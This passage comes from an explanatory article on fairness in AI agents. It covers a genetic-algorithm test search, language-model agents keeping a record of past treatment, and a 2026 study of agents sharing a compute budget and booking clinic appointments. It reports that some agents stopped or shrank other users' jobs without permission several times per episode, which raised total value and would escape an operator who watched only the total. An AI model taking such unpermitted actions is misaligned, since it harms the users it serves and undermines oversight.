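FairTest is a genetic algorithm, so it combines and alters the most promising runs to produce new ones. It favours runs that were unfair, runs that a separate model predicts will be unfair, and runs in which the policy rated actions almost equally, so a small disturbance could change the outcome. With 18,000 runs per test, it found on average 221% more failures than the best competing method across three simulated environments and two learning algorithms.

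These counts don't show how often a system is unfair in normal use, because the search is designed to find failures. Finding none wouldn't prove that none exist. Jain's index also uses only the final totals, so a run in which one agent waits a long time and then catches up would count as fair. But the same kind of search could test a policy with QFair attached, if the tester measured what each stakeholder received instead of what each agent earned.

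### Agents that can read their own history

The restaurant-booking assistant would probably run on a language model today, so it may already have a record of past treatment. Siddique and colleagues point out that a language model's earlier output stays in its context, the text it reads before producing more. An assistant that has booked ten dinners in one conversation can check whose favourite it chose each time. For later conversations, it needs a stored memory, such as a file of past bookings. Neither record requires retraining the model, but the assistant still has to use what it reads.

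A direct test would have the same agent serve the same people many times, with and without the record, and compare what each person received. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied whether people who share a resource do better with one agent for everybody or with an agent each. They looked only at single episodes, so their results are only indirect evidence about the value of a record.

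In one of the four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams of separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% and 12%, respectively. These figures measure total value, so they don't show that the single agent was fairer.

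Paliskara and colleagues measured how evenly agents spread results among users in the ten scenarios with four users, again with Jain's index. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's GPT models. Agents using the GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually had a higher total value, so an operator who looked only at the total would have had no reason to object.

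Another environment shows that agents can have the information they need and still fail. Agents had to find urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic, and in half of the scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, when the Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action 57% of the time. Telling the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on what they heard from other callers and to book before ending the call raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5, and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5.

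The facts in that experiment concerned medical urgency rather than past treatment, but a booking assistant could fail in the same way. It might have a complete list of past dinners and still choose pizza again because most of the group asked for it. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the tally in ordinary software, as the Virtual Token Counter does for processor time, and telling the agent how to use it. A shield could also overrule the agent when somebody has waited too long. Dinners are easy to count, but if the agent gives advice or writes summaries, someone first has to decide how much each user has benefited.
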